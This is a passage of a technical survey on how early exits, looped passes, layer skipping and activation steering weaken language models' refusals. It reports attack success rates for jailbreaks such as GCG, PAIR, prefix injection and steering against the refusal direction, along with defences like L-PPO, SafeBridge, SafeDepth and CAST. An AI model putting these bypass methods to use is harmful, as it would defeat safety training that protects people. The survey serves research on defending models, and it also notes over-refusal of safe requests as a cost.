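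LLaVA-1.5 combines an image encoder with the language model Vicuna 7B. The encoder's 24 layers turn a picture into vectors, and a small network converts these into inputs that Vicuna processes together with the user's text. In training, the vectors came from the encoder's second-to-last layer. All the layers produce vectors of the same size, so whoever runs the model can stop the encoder early and pass on an earlier layer's vectors.

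In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects refusals by pairing harmful written requests with harmless pictures, such as a zoo or a city skyline. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 refused when given the normal vectors but complied when given those from layer 18.

The table gives the share of harmful replies for 100 combinations of ten requests and ten pictures, before and after L-PPO, the researchers' proposed safety training. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, judged the replies, as did three human raters, who each assessed a sample of 200.

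| Encoder stops at | Llama Guard, before | Llama Guard, after | Human raters, before | Human raters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–8 | 75.4% | 45.2% | 29.5% | 17.5% |
| Layers 9–16 | 70.0% | 47.5% | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| Layers 17–24 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 66.0% | 12.7% |

Llama Guard found the most harm at the earliest layers, where the human raters found the least. On a second set of requests, taken from AdvBench, Llama Guard again found the most harm at the earliest layers (83%), but the human raters found the most at the middle layers (83%, compared with 40% at the earliest).

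The human ratings are probably more reliable than Llama Guard's. The raters agreed closely, and early exits sometimes produced incoherent text that Llama Guard classified poorly. It flagged a reply that only claimed the model could do what the user asked, and it once flagged a single Cyrillic letter. The earliest exits have little practical use. With vectors from layers 1 to 8, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 25% on ordinary questions about pictures, compared with 74% for layers 17 to 24.

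It is harder to tell how much of the harm comes from stopping early, because the last row of the table averages early exits together with the normal layer, whose own rate appears only in a chart.

The harmful text in Bachu and colleagues' experiment must come from the language model, which still runs all 32 of its layers. The encoder processes only the picture, and a picture of a zoo contains no instructions for making a weapon. The experiment therefore doesn't support their description of harmful information as unevenly distributed across the encoder's layers. An appendix to the paper gives a more convincing explanation, which is that the language model's safety training didn't include the vectors produced by exiting the encoder early, so its learned refusals don't carry over to them. If so, the early exit disrupts the refusal and the complete language model generates the answer, much as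 in early decoding of Llama 2.

### Training LLaVA-1.5 for one exit at a time

L-PPO is a small change to PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. A second model, trained on 160,000 human comparisons of replies, gives each reply to a harmful request a score r. Training then increases

r − η D

where D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and η sets how much that movement counts against the score. The second term discourages the model from giving up its general abilities to get a better safety score. Ordinary PPO would use the encoder's normal vectors throughout, whereas L-PPO uses the vectors from whichever earlier layer the developer wants to protect. The encoder stays fixed, and only some small matrices added to the language model change.

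L-PPO lowered the harmful share, averaged over all layers, from 65% to 38% according to Llama Guard and from 50% to 17% according to human raters. Training the model to imitate safe replies to the same requests lowered Llama Guard's figure only to 55%. L-PPO did not make the model noticeably less useful. The model's accuracy on questions about pictures fell by half a percentage point, and it refused about 4% of safe requests, slightly fewer than before. Some of its new replies expressed confusion rather than a principled refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you're asking."

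L-PPO trains for one layer at a time. Bachu and colleagues leave training for all layers at once to future work, and warn that it could weaken the protection at each layer and make the model less useful. A developer who supports several exits would therefore need a separately trained version of the model for each, or evidence that training for one exit protects the others.

### How a looped model produces several outputs

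A looped model runs the same stack of layers several times for each token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced a family of such models called Ouro, in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The smaller has 24 layers and the larger 48, and both normally make four passes through the stack. If M stands for the whole stack and h_t is a token's state after pass t, then

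h_t = M(h_(t−1))

and the output step can turn any h_t into probabilities for the next token. Training measures the prediction error L_t after every pass and minimises

Σ p_t L_t − β H(p)

where p_t is the probability that the model stops after pass t. The entropy H(p) is highest when the model is equally likely to stop after any pass, so the second term keeps the training from concentrating on the last one.

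A small component called an exit gate determines when the model stops. After each pass, the gate outputs a probability of stopping there, and the model stops once the accumulated probability reaches a threshold the operator sets. If the gate outputs 0.2 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, the accumulated probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model would answer after two passes.

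This makes an intermediate state in Ouro quite different from one in Llama 2, which the logit lens can read only approximately. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, point out that a looped model's intermediate states can be read without approximation, because every pass ends at the same place in the network. In six of the eight looped models they studied, including all four versions of Ouro, the top-ranked token after the first pass was already the final one for 76 to 89% of the tokens in an answer.

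The remaining tokens can still change the whole reply. Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro 1.4B on whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, and its answer after two passes matched its answer after four in only 36% of 1,000 cases. A model whose answers change this often between passes could also switch from refusing to complying.

Early evidence suggested that this risk was greatest when the model stopped early. On 330 plainly worded harmful requests, Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro's answers became safer as the number of passes rose from one to eight, even though it was trained with only four. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that reducing the number of loops removes refusals.

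### Attacks on Ouro at four depths

That conclusion doesn't hold for jailbreaks. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested both sizes of Ouro with three automated attacks. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, AutoDAN evolves whole prompts by combining and mutating earlier ones, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request in response to feedback. The requests came from four public benchmarks. The researchers built each attack against one depth, from one pass to four, then tried it at all four depths. With 16 pairs of depths, 3 attacks and 4 benchmarks, this gave 192 conditions for each model.

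The average attack success rate for the models as released was 50% for the smaller one and 66% for the larger. After preference training with DPO, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, the rates were 21% and 45%. After SafeBridge, a method the researchers designed for looped models, they were 5% and 10%. The table breaks these averages down by the number of passes the model made before answering.

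| Model and training | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, as released | 30% | 49% | 62% | 61% |
| 1.4B, DPO | 19% | 3% | 27% | 35% |
| 1.4B, SafeBridge | 12% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 2.6B, as released | 48% | 70% | 73% | 71% |
| 2.6B, DPO | 34% | 47% | 62% | 38% |
| 2.6B, SafeBridge | 14% | 8% | 9% | 8% |

In the released models, jailbreaks worked better after three or four passes than after one. This is evidence against the idea that early passes work out a harmful answer and later ones cover it with a refusal. It is more direct evidence than early decoding gave for Llama 2, because each reply comes entirely from one depth. One attack on the larger DPO-trained model failed after one and three passes but succeeded after two and four, so extra passes don't consistently move a model toward either refusing or complying.

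Testing only the final depth can therefore miss the depth where attacks succeed most often. Against the larger model after DPO, attacks succeeded 38% of the time at four passes and 62% at three. An attacker doesn't need to know where the model will stop, because attacks often work at depths other than the one they target. Against the same model, attacks built for two passes succeeded 66% of the time at three passes, slightly more often than attacks built for three passes.

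Some of the successes may be less serious than they sound. The classifier that judged the replies was instructed to accept attempts containing errors, so the rates don't measure whether the answers would work. Before DPO, the researchers had trained the models on examples that draft an answer, check it against a safety policy and then decide whether to give it. In one published example, the model outlined a plan, judged it unsafe and refused, but the classifier still counted a success. Such drafts may help explain why the larger model's attack success rate at four passes, on harmful requests with no jailbreak, unexpectedly rose from 28% to 69% after this training and was still 54% after DPO.

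### Why training one pass changes the others

Ouro uses the same weights on every pass, so a developer can't adjust one pass without affecting the rest. The draft-and-check training and DPO both used only the output of the fourth pass, but in the smaller model they also had a large effect on the second. After two passes, the DPO-trained model had an attack success rate of only 3%, largely because it refused too much. It also refused 63% of the safe questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless, up from 8% before any of this training. After four passes, the trained model refused fewer than 2% of them.

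As a remedy, Wang and colleagues trained on all four outputs and averaged the losses, a method they called LoopDPO. Its average attack success rates were 22% and 45%, no better than those of ordinary DPO.

One reason may be the DPO loss itself. For each reply, let r be the increase in the logarithm of its probability since training began. DPO minimises

−log σ(β (r_better − r_worse))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Only the difference between the replies matters, so the loss can fall even if both become more likely. In 32,656 of the 73,907 training pairs, or 44%, both replies were unsafe, and DPO then teaches the model to favour one unsafe answer over another. Averaging over four depths repeats this lesson four times. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a variant called SafeDPO dropped those pairs, trained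 only the fourth pass and did about as well as DPO.

### How SafeBridge works

SafeBridge gives the second, third and fourth passes a few parameters of their own. If u is the output of one layer during pass d, SafeBridge changes it to

z = u (1 + tanh a_d) + b_d

where a_d and b_d are vectors that belong to that layer and that pass, and the multiplication is separate for each number in the state. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, a_d can shrink a number towards zero or nearly double it, and b_d can shift it. The shared weights can then stay useful for every pass while these vectors make corrections for each one. SafeBridge also adds a connection, the "bridge", that feeds the state from the second pass directly into the end of later passes. The researchers chose the second pass because it had been relatively safe. All these additions come to 299,008 parameters in the smaller model,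 about 0.02% of its size.

The training adds a penalty for each reply taken alone:

log(1 + exp(1 − sβr))

where s is 1 for a safe reply and −1 for an unsafe one. This penalty falls as safe replies become more likely and unsafe ones less likely, so a pair of unsafe replies now pushes both down. SafeBridge also gives extra weight to whichever pass has the largest loss, and penalises the model if a reply's safety score gets worse from one pass to the next.

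Wang and colleagues removed the method's components one at a time from the smaller model and repeated the attacks on one benchmark. The complete method had an average attack success rate of 4.4%. Without the depth-specific vectors, the average rose to 15.4%, and the rate in the worst single condition rose from 24% to 59%. Without the penalty for individual replies, the average was 20.8%. Depth-specific parameters seem to matter, especially in the worst cases, but the penalty, which identifies unsafe replies, mattered more on average. LoopDPO lacked both, so its failure doesn't show that averaging over depths would be useless with a better loss.

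SafeBridge did not obviously damage the models' general abilities. At four passes, both sizes scored higher than the released versions on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and refused no more of the safe XSTest questions (6% and 10%). At two passes, however, the smaller model still refused 52% of those questions, so its 1% attack success rate at that depth is weak evidence that a model can be safe without becoming less useful.

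The attack results also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The researchers reused one set of attack prompts across all trained versions of each model size, so they did not test attacks designed for SafeBridge. Someone with the SafeBridge weights could search for new prompts. Even with the existing prompts, PAIR's success rate on the larger SafeBridge model rose to 24% when the researchers tried the versions built against all four depths, compared with 87% for the same four attempts after DPO.

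### Skipping layers in Llama 3 8B

Other methods skip some layers of an ordinary model. A small component called a router decides, for each token at each layer, whether to run the layer or pass the state along. *SafeDepth* tested two such systems built on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The full model gave unsafe answers to 8% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. The rate was 42% with FlexiDepth, which can skip layers from the seventeenth onward, and 31% with DiffSkip, which skips only the feed-forward parts.

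FlexiDepth's harm to safety came mostly from skipping layers while the model read the prompt. Running every layer during prompt reading, and allowing skipping only while the model wrote its answer, cut the unsafe rate from 42% to 10%. Allowing skipping only during prompt reading cut it to just 36%. Another test restored one skipped layer at a time during prompt reading. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 cut the unsafe rate from 50% to 22%, but restoring layer 32 had no effect.

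These failures can occur even when the model's activations encode that a request is harmful. The researchers trained linear probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the probe at layer 16 scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. Of 200 harmful requests, 62 received a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 classified them as harmful. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21, but wrote one when it skipped that layer while processing the prompt.

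Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in only six combinations of request and layer, and left the refusal unchanged in 170. FlexiDepth's much higher failure rate comes from skipping many layers at once.

Removing layers permanently has a similar effect. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), researchers cut layers out of several families of small language models. The models' refusal rate for unsafe requests fell from 66–97%, depending on the family, to 29–51%. Further training with safety examples can restore refusals, including unwanted refusals of harmless requests. A Qwen model retrained this way went back to refusing almost all unsafe requests and about half of the harmless ones. Another recovery method, which used no safety examples, left the model refusing 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

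### SafeDepth's remedy and its cost

SafeDepth keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a new router to take safety into account. When the router skips a layer for a token, a small network called an adapter estimates what the layer would have done to the token's state. SafeDepth still computes the keys and values that later tokens use to attend to that token. Without them, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 67% to under 1%.

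The first stage of training teaches the router to save computation without changing the model's text too much. The second stage looks for the router decisions behind unsafe answers. For a request that produced an unsafe answer, it changes the router's decision at one layer for the whole prompt and generates the answer again. If the new answer is safe, the method changes the decision for individual tokens at that layer to find which ones matter. The router then learns to make the changes that worked, which may mean running a layer it had skipped or skipping one it had run.

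| Test | Complete model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 3.8% | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 25.3% |
| Unsafe answers, JailbreakBench attacks | 4.5% | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Safe questions refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

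SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth but less safe than the complete model on all five sets of harmful requests. On WildJailbreak it used about a third more computation than the complete model, because unsafe answers are longer than refusals. It did save computation on ordinary work, using 30% less than the complete model on the mathematics problems, where its accuracy was 67% compared with the complete model's 70%.

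The simpler change to FlexiDepth, running every layer while processing the prompt, gave fewer unsafe answers on WildJailbreak (10%) than SafeDepth did, but the model then refused 28% of the safe XSTest questions. SafeDepth's main advantage over this change is that it refuses far fewer harmless requests.

### Supported exits and ordinary middle layers

When a developer lets a model answer after two passes, or lets a router skip layers, users can receive the shortened run's output without any access to activations. A harmful answer from that run is as serious as one from the full model. Each exit produces complete replies, so the developer can test it with the usual prompts and train it with the usual scores. Ouro has only four exits, and the SafeBridge results suggest that one set of weights can be made much safer at all of them.

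SafeBridge supervised only passes two to four, and its protection was weakest on the first pass, where attacks succeeded 12% and 14% of the time in the two models. The gap is clearer for plain requests. After SafeBridge, the first pass still gave harmful answers to 15% of them in the smaller model and 17% in the larger, while no later pass exceeded 2%. Some safety did carry over to the first pass, since the corresponding rates after DPO were 34% and 44%. But the first pass already had an unusual advantage, because Ouro's original training had taught it to produce text through the same output step as the later passes.

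The middle layers of an ordinary model have had no such training. If a layer produces only fragments, methods such as L-PPO and SafeBridge have no reply to score or reward. Results from LLaVA-1.5 hint at this problem. In the human ratings, L-PPO lowered the share of harmful replies by 53 percentage points for the last eight encoder layers but by only 12 for the first eight. Bachu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at early layers to incoherent replies that their reward model judged poorly. A developer could train every middle layer first to write fluently and then to refuse, but this would turn layers that can't currently produce a coherent reply into working exits and give someone with the weights more outputs to attack.

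A defence for ordinary layers would instead have to target what the activations represent, as the entropy defence did for single edited facts in GPT-J. The three designs don't show whether this can work for longer answers, because the researchers scored replies and did not look for the answer in the activations of a model that refused. Counting lost refusals is a poor substitute for checking the activations. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise twice the size of Ouro 1.4B's starting state at the last token of the prompt, and the model's refusal rate on safety-related requests fell from 73% to 25%. Of the 73 overturned refusals, only 12 became answers that followed the harmful request. In 24 others, the model misread the question and answered a harmless one, and in 25 it began to reason but never reached an answer.

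## Activation steering through hosted services

Customers of a steering service get complete replies instead of the word lists that a lens produces, because every layer still runs when they change the model's activations. In experiments on open models, pushing activations towards concepts with no obvious link to safety, such as self-awareness or brand identity, made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused. A service that blocks only the steering options with dangerous-sounding names therefore leaves much of the risk in place.

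### Ember and hosted access today

In December 2024 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, launched Ember, an online service for adjusting two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire had extracted features with sparse autoencoders and given them readable names, such as "conciseness". Customers could turn a feature up or down themselves, or describe the behaviour they wanted and let the software pick features and strengths.

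Ember also let customers extract the strength of each feature in a text. Goodfire used three features to classify the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. Feature strengths only summarize an activation, so they aren't enough for the logit lens, which requires the full list of numbers.

McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists three safeguards that the company put in place before the launch. Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers had to apply for access to the removed features, and Goodfire vetted their requests. By February 2026 the company had withdrawn the service, according to an update to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The update gives no reason.

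Anthropic ran a more limited trial in 2024. Developers could strengthen a subset of Claude's internal features, but Anthropic did not intend the interface for products and reserved the right to change or end it at any time (The Decoder, *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*).

The software for offering such access has since improved. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a plug-in for vLLM, a major open-source program for running models on a server. One mode records chosen activations and another alters them, and the November 2026 version slows text generation only slightly. Whoever runs the server configures the plug-in, so the same software could support a service that returns activations or one that only accepts changes. Model size is not much of an obstacle either. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes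 recording 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and steering it while it reasoned.

These tools are for whoever runs the model, and it is unclear whether any company now offers outside customers what Ember did. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes a steering playground that the financial company Ramp built on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Users can add vectors at selected layers, but the description doesn't mention returning activations to them.

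### How a steering vector works

A steering vector v is usually a mean difference between activations from contrasting examples. To make one for sycophancy, for instance, a developer writes questions with two possible answers, one sycophantic and one not. The model reads each question once with each answer, and the developer records its state at the answer letter:

v = average of [h(question, answer with the trait) − h(question, answer without it)]

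The two texts differ only in that letter, so most of what they have in common cancels out. When the model later runs on a user's prompt, the software replaces the state h of each token at a chosen layer with

h + m v

where m sets the strength. A positive m pushes the model towards the trait and a negative m pushes it away. Ember's features worked in much the same way, except that a sparse autoencoder supplied the direction.

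### Persona steering in Llama 2 13B chat

The paper that introduced early decoding is mainly about steering. Ghandeharioun and colleagues made vectors for different user personas, such as curious, altruistic, selfish and unlawful ones. For each persona, they wrote roughly 100 statements, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and averaged the differences between the two answers. They then added or subtracted each vector while Llama 2 13B chat processed the same 100 reworded requests as in the early-decoding experiment.

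Subtracting the "selfish user" vector at layer 13 raised the response rate by about 14 percentage points, from 39% to 53%. The paper's figure of a 35% increase is relative to the starting rate. Steering directly against refusal raised the rate only to about 42%. Describing the user in words was also less effective. Most statements about an antisocial user made the model less likely to answer, and among the favourable descriptions only "curious" clearly made it more likely to. Part of the 14-point gain probably comes from disturbing the activations in any way, because even adding the "prefers coffee to tea" vector raised the rate more than steering against refusal did.

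To find out why persona steering worked, the researchers used Patchscopes to have the model describe its own steered activations. When they subtracted the "selfish user" vector, the model tended to give innocent reasons for a request. For example, it attributed a question about making a loud noise with household items to a wish for a fun do-it-yourself project. The model had to give some motive because the prompt asked for one, but it gave more suspicious motives when the researchers added the vector instead. This suggests that persona steering can change how a model interprets a request as well as whether it refuses.

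### The refusal direction and the 2026 audit

Researchers find a model's refusal direction in a similar way to a steering vector, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones:

r = average h(harmful requests) − average h(harmless requests)

Here h is the state at the last token of the prompt. This gives one candidate for each layer, and the researchers keep the candidate that best controls refusal on a separate set of prompts. Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, found that adding this direction makes a model refuse and removing it makes the model comply. The usual measure of how far a steering vector overlaps with it is cosine similarity,

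cos(v, r) = v·r / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.88 between their "selfish user" vector and a refusal vector, which would explain why subtracting the persona vector reduced refusals. But they built both vectors from questions in which "Yes" meant that the trait was present. Their vectors for refusing and for fulfilling requests, which should be opposites, were also very similar in the early layers. Part of the 0.88 similarity may therefore come only from the shared "Yes" answer.

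*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, March 2026) tested the connection more thoroughly by steering six open models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors targeted traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of them explicitly about refusal. The researchers sent each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both as written and with two simple jailbreaks. One, prefix injection, tells the model to begin its reply with a set sentence, and the other forbids apologies and refusals.

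Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the model, trait and jailbreak. In the paper's main example, Qwen 14B gave unsafe answers to 4% of the requests without steering or a jailbreak, and to 80% when the researchers combined the self-awareness vector with a jailbreak.

Most changes were much smaller. Averaged over all traits and strengths, steering changed the success rate by 1.5 to 4.2 points without a jailbreak. With prefix injection, the average change ranged from 1.4 points in the smallest Qwen model to 20.6 in Qwen 14B. Steering was therefore most dangerous when combined with an attack on the prompt.

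A trait's name was a poor guide to how steering towards it affected safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them safer. Overlap with the refusal direction was a far better predictor, explaining between 85% and 91% of the variation in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest Qwen model. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised attack success, while those that pointed along it lowered attack success and could also make the model refuse harmless requests.

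The relationship was steepest in Qwen 32B, where a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction was 0.1 lower than another's raised attack success by about 19 points more for each unit of m. These figures come only from prefix injection, where the pattern was clearest, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. That is enough to show a strong relationship among these vectors, but not to guarantee that a new vector with little overlap with the refusal direction would be safe.

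### Features with harmless names

Some vectors that barely overlap with the refusal direction can also stop a model from refusing. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from Goodfire's sparse autoencoder and, for comparison, with 1,000 random directions. The steering strength they used lowered the model's MMLU score by less than one percentage point. They tested the steered model on the 100 requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the unsteered model refused. On average, steering with either a feature or a random direction produced a harmful answer 4.6% of the time.

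The study also reports that 817 of the 1,000 features broke refusal on at least one request and 353 on at least five (a figure caption gives 668 for the latter). The first number is less alarming than it sounds, because a vector that succeeds 4.6% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts. The average success rate is more informative, and by that measure named features were no more dangerous than random vectors.

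Steering with these features was no safer. The most effective ones had harmless-sounding names such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". The researchers tried "brand identity" on Ember itself, with its default settings, and got harmful replies to two requests. One reply began by refusing to write a scam email but then provided one. Goodfire's list of banned features did not include "brand identity", and its input and output filters evidently let both exchanges through.

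Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between features that broke refusal and the refusal direction, which seems to contradict the March audit. The two studies may have measured different effects. The researchers added vectors three-quarters as long as the model's average activation, and vectors that large may disrupt refusal by disturbing the computation in general. The audit used trait vectors, and its clearest pattern appeared when a jailbreak had already weakened the model's refusals.

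For a service like Ember, blocking features with harmful names is a weak safeguard. A feature's name describes the kind of text in which it is normally active, not what happens when a customer amplifies it in other text. Screening each feature against a few harmful requests would also be unreliable, because how well a feature worked on one category of request barely predicted how well it worked on another. The best single feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests.

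Limiting steering strength would help somewhat. In a test with one harmful request, steering with features succeeded 1% of the time at the strength used above and 0.2% of the time at two-thirds of that strength. A service could also filter the model's replies, which has the advantage of not depending on which feature caused the harm, or run classifiers on the model's activations.

A service that accepts any steering vector takes on more risk than one that offers only a menu of features. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each overcome the model's refusal of the same request. The averaged vector produced harmful answers to 63% of the other requests in Falcon3-7B, compared with 6% for random vectors, and to 50% in Llama 3.1 70B, twice the random rate. It was less successful on Qwen2.5 32B. Building the vector required only the ability to steer the model and see its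 replies.

Random steering has no clear advantage over asking the model again. If ten random vectors each had an independent 4.6% chance of success, together they would succeed on at most 38% of requests. Howard and colleagues did at least as well on some models by sampling ten ordinary replies, though the models and graders differ. The averaged vector does seem to have an advantage, since it succeeded on 50 to 63% of requests in two models with only one attempt per request.

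### Steering by developers

Steering can also help attackers who cannot steer the model themselves. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who steers a chatbot to make it more useful and an attacker who can only send it prompts. They made one vector from harmless requests to reduce needless refusals, and another to make the model answer in JSON, a standard data format. The first cut Gemma 7B's needless refusals from 18% to 1%, and the second raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

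Both vectors also made jailbreaks more effective, and in some cases automated attacks succeeded nearly 99% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the first few tokens of the reply. A model more likely to open with an agreeable phrase or a curly bracket is less likely to open with a refusal. Early decoding exploited the same weakness in Llama 2.

A developer who builds a steering vector from a shared dataset also risks using examples that a malicious contributor has altered. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes how such changes could make a vector for bullet-point formatting, for example, also suppress refusal.

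Goodfire proposed steering as a defence. Ember could detect a likely jailbreak and turn up the model's refusal feature. The company said this would make the model much harder to jailbreak without affecting performance, latency or cost. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering for safety on every prompt lowered accuracy and made the model refuse more safe requests. Steering only when a classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe, which is closer to Goodfire's proposal, avoided much of this damage but protected the model less, because the classifier missed some unsafe prompts.

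### Correcting the vector

If a steering vector weakens safety because it overlaps with the refusal direction, subtracting the overlap should make it safer. With r scaled to a length of 1, the corrected vector is

v − (v·r) r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and v is (−0.6, 0.8), v points partly against refusal. The correction leaves (0, 0.8), which is at right angles to r.

Li and colleagues applied this correction to all their trait vectors, but it reduced the average effect of steering on attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. With prefix injection, the average change in attack success for Qwen 14B fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. These reductions are surprisingly small if overlap explains 85% or more of the variation. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the part that the correction removed. Under either explanation,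 overlap with the refusal direction would be a good indicator of which vectors are dangerous but only a small part of why they are dangerous.

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, proposed learning which direction to remove. Their method, called CAST, searches for a direction s that minimises

L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε₁ and L_refusal ≤ ε₂

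L_safety measures how much steering lowers the model's probability of using typical refusal words on harmful prompts. L_effect measures how far the correction changes the intended behaviour, and L_refusal measures any increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The limits ε₁ and ε₂ prevent the search from making the vector safe by making it useless or by making the model refuse everything. The method then subtracts the part of v that lies along s, just as the simpler correction subtracts the part along r.

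The table gives attack success rates averaged over three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven ways of presenting harmful requests, six of them jailbreaks.

| Model | Not steered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

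CAST removed nearly all the added risk in Llama and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The difference was larger in the worst case. Removing the refusal direction left Llama's highest success rate at 51%, the same as with the original vectors, while CAST reduced it to 8%. The search used only three simple jailbreak templates, but the protection carried over to three automated attacks outside the search. The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. Refusals of borderline but safe questions rose by up to about 4 percentage points compared with the original steering.

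Li and Kasneci chose three traits that are unusually easy to steer, and vectors with weaker effects may leave less room for correction. They also assume that whoever steers the model wants it to stay safe and that the attacker can only write prompts. This fits a company that steers its own chatbot, but on a service like Ember, the attacker may be the customer who chooses the vector. The provider could correct each vector before applying it, but the customer could look for vectors that still work after the correction. The study did not test this.

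### Training on altered activations

A provider can instead make the model itself harder to steer. In latent adversarial training, the developer alters the model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to behave safely despite the changes. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) is the main paper on the method.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, tested a version of Llama 3 8B with this training on 572 harmful prompts. When they forced the reply to start with a particular agreeable word, the ordinary model failed to refuse 93% of the time, while the trained model always refused. When they steered against the refusal direction, the trained model failed to refuse 91% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. The training therefore protected well against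 that forced opening but hardly at all against steering. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so the 91% may include replies that were useless to an attacker.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, developed a layer-by-layer version. They added random noise, scaled to resemble the model's own activations, to one layer at a time to find the layers where noise most often stopped the model from refusing. They then trained the model to give its original safe reply despite noise at those layers. After 20 training steps, they blended the new weights with the old ones to preserve general ability.

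| Model | Attack success at the weakest layer, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 60% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 36% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35% | 30% |

The benefit was large in the first two models and slight in the third. Accuracy on school mathematics and common-sense questions stayed within 5 percentage points of the original. However, the main test used the same kind of random noise as the training, so it doesn't show how the trained models handle changes calculated to favour a harmful reply. A determined customer would look for such changes, which are much more effective than random noise. At the weakest layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before training, they succeeded on 82% of 100 requests, compared with 41% for random noise.

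### States that no prompt can reach

Mishra and colleagues prove that steered activations almost never match those from any real prompt. They use this to argue against treating successful steering as a sign that a model's safety training is fragile for everyone, as researchers often do. A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, and each produces one set of activations, so these sets are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves the state off one of these points, and the chance of landing exactly on another is zero. The proof covers both random vectors and those made from mean differences. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's state at one token, the steered state almost certainly diverges from that prompt's at the next.

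The proof concerns exact matches, so it doesn't rule out a prompt that produces nearly the same state. The researchers searched for such a prompt in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They checked every token in the vocabulary at each position, and the steered states stayed far from the states that any of the tokens produced. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which the model refused as normal. The researchers also put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the request. With enough examples the model complied, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The proof also doesn't cover the rounding that many services use to save memory, although the pattern held in one heavily rounded model.

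These results limit what we can infer from steering experiments about ordinary chat users. A steering attack on an open model is not evidence that a prompt could do the same to a closed one, or that the closed model is safe. A prompt can lead to the same harmful answer through different activations. For example, forcing the first word of the response worked nearly as well as steering on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, without reproducing the steered states.

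The same result means that tests with prompts alone can't cover the states that a steering service's customers can create. The provider would have to test the model while steering it, across the features, strengths and combinations the service allows.

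## Reconstructing prompts in split and distributed inference

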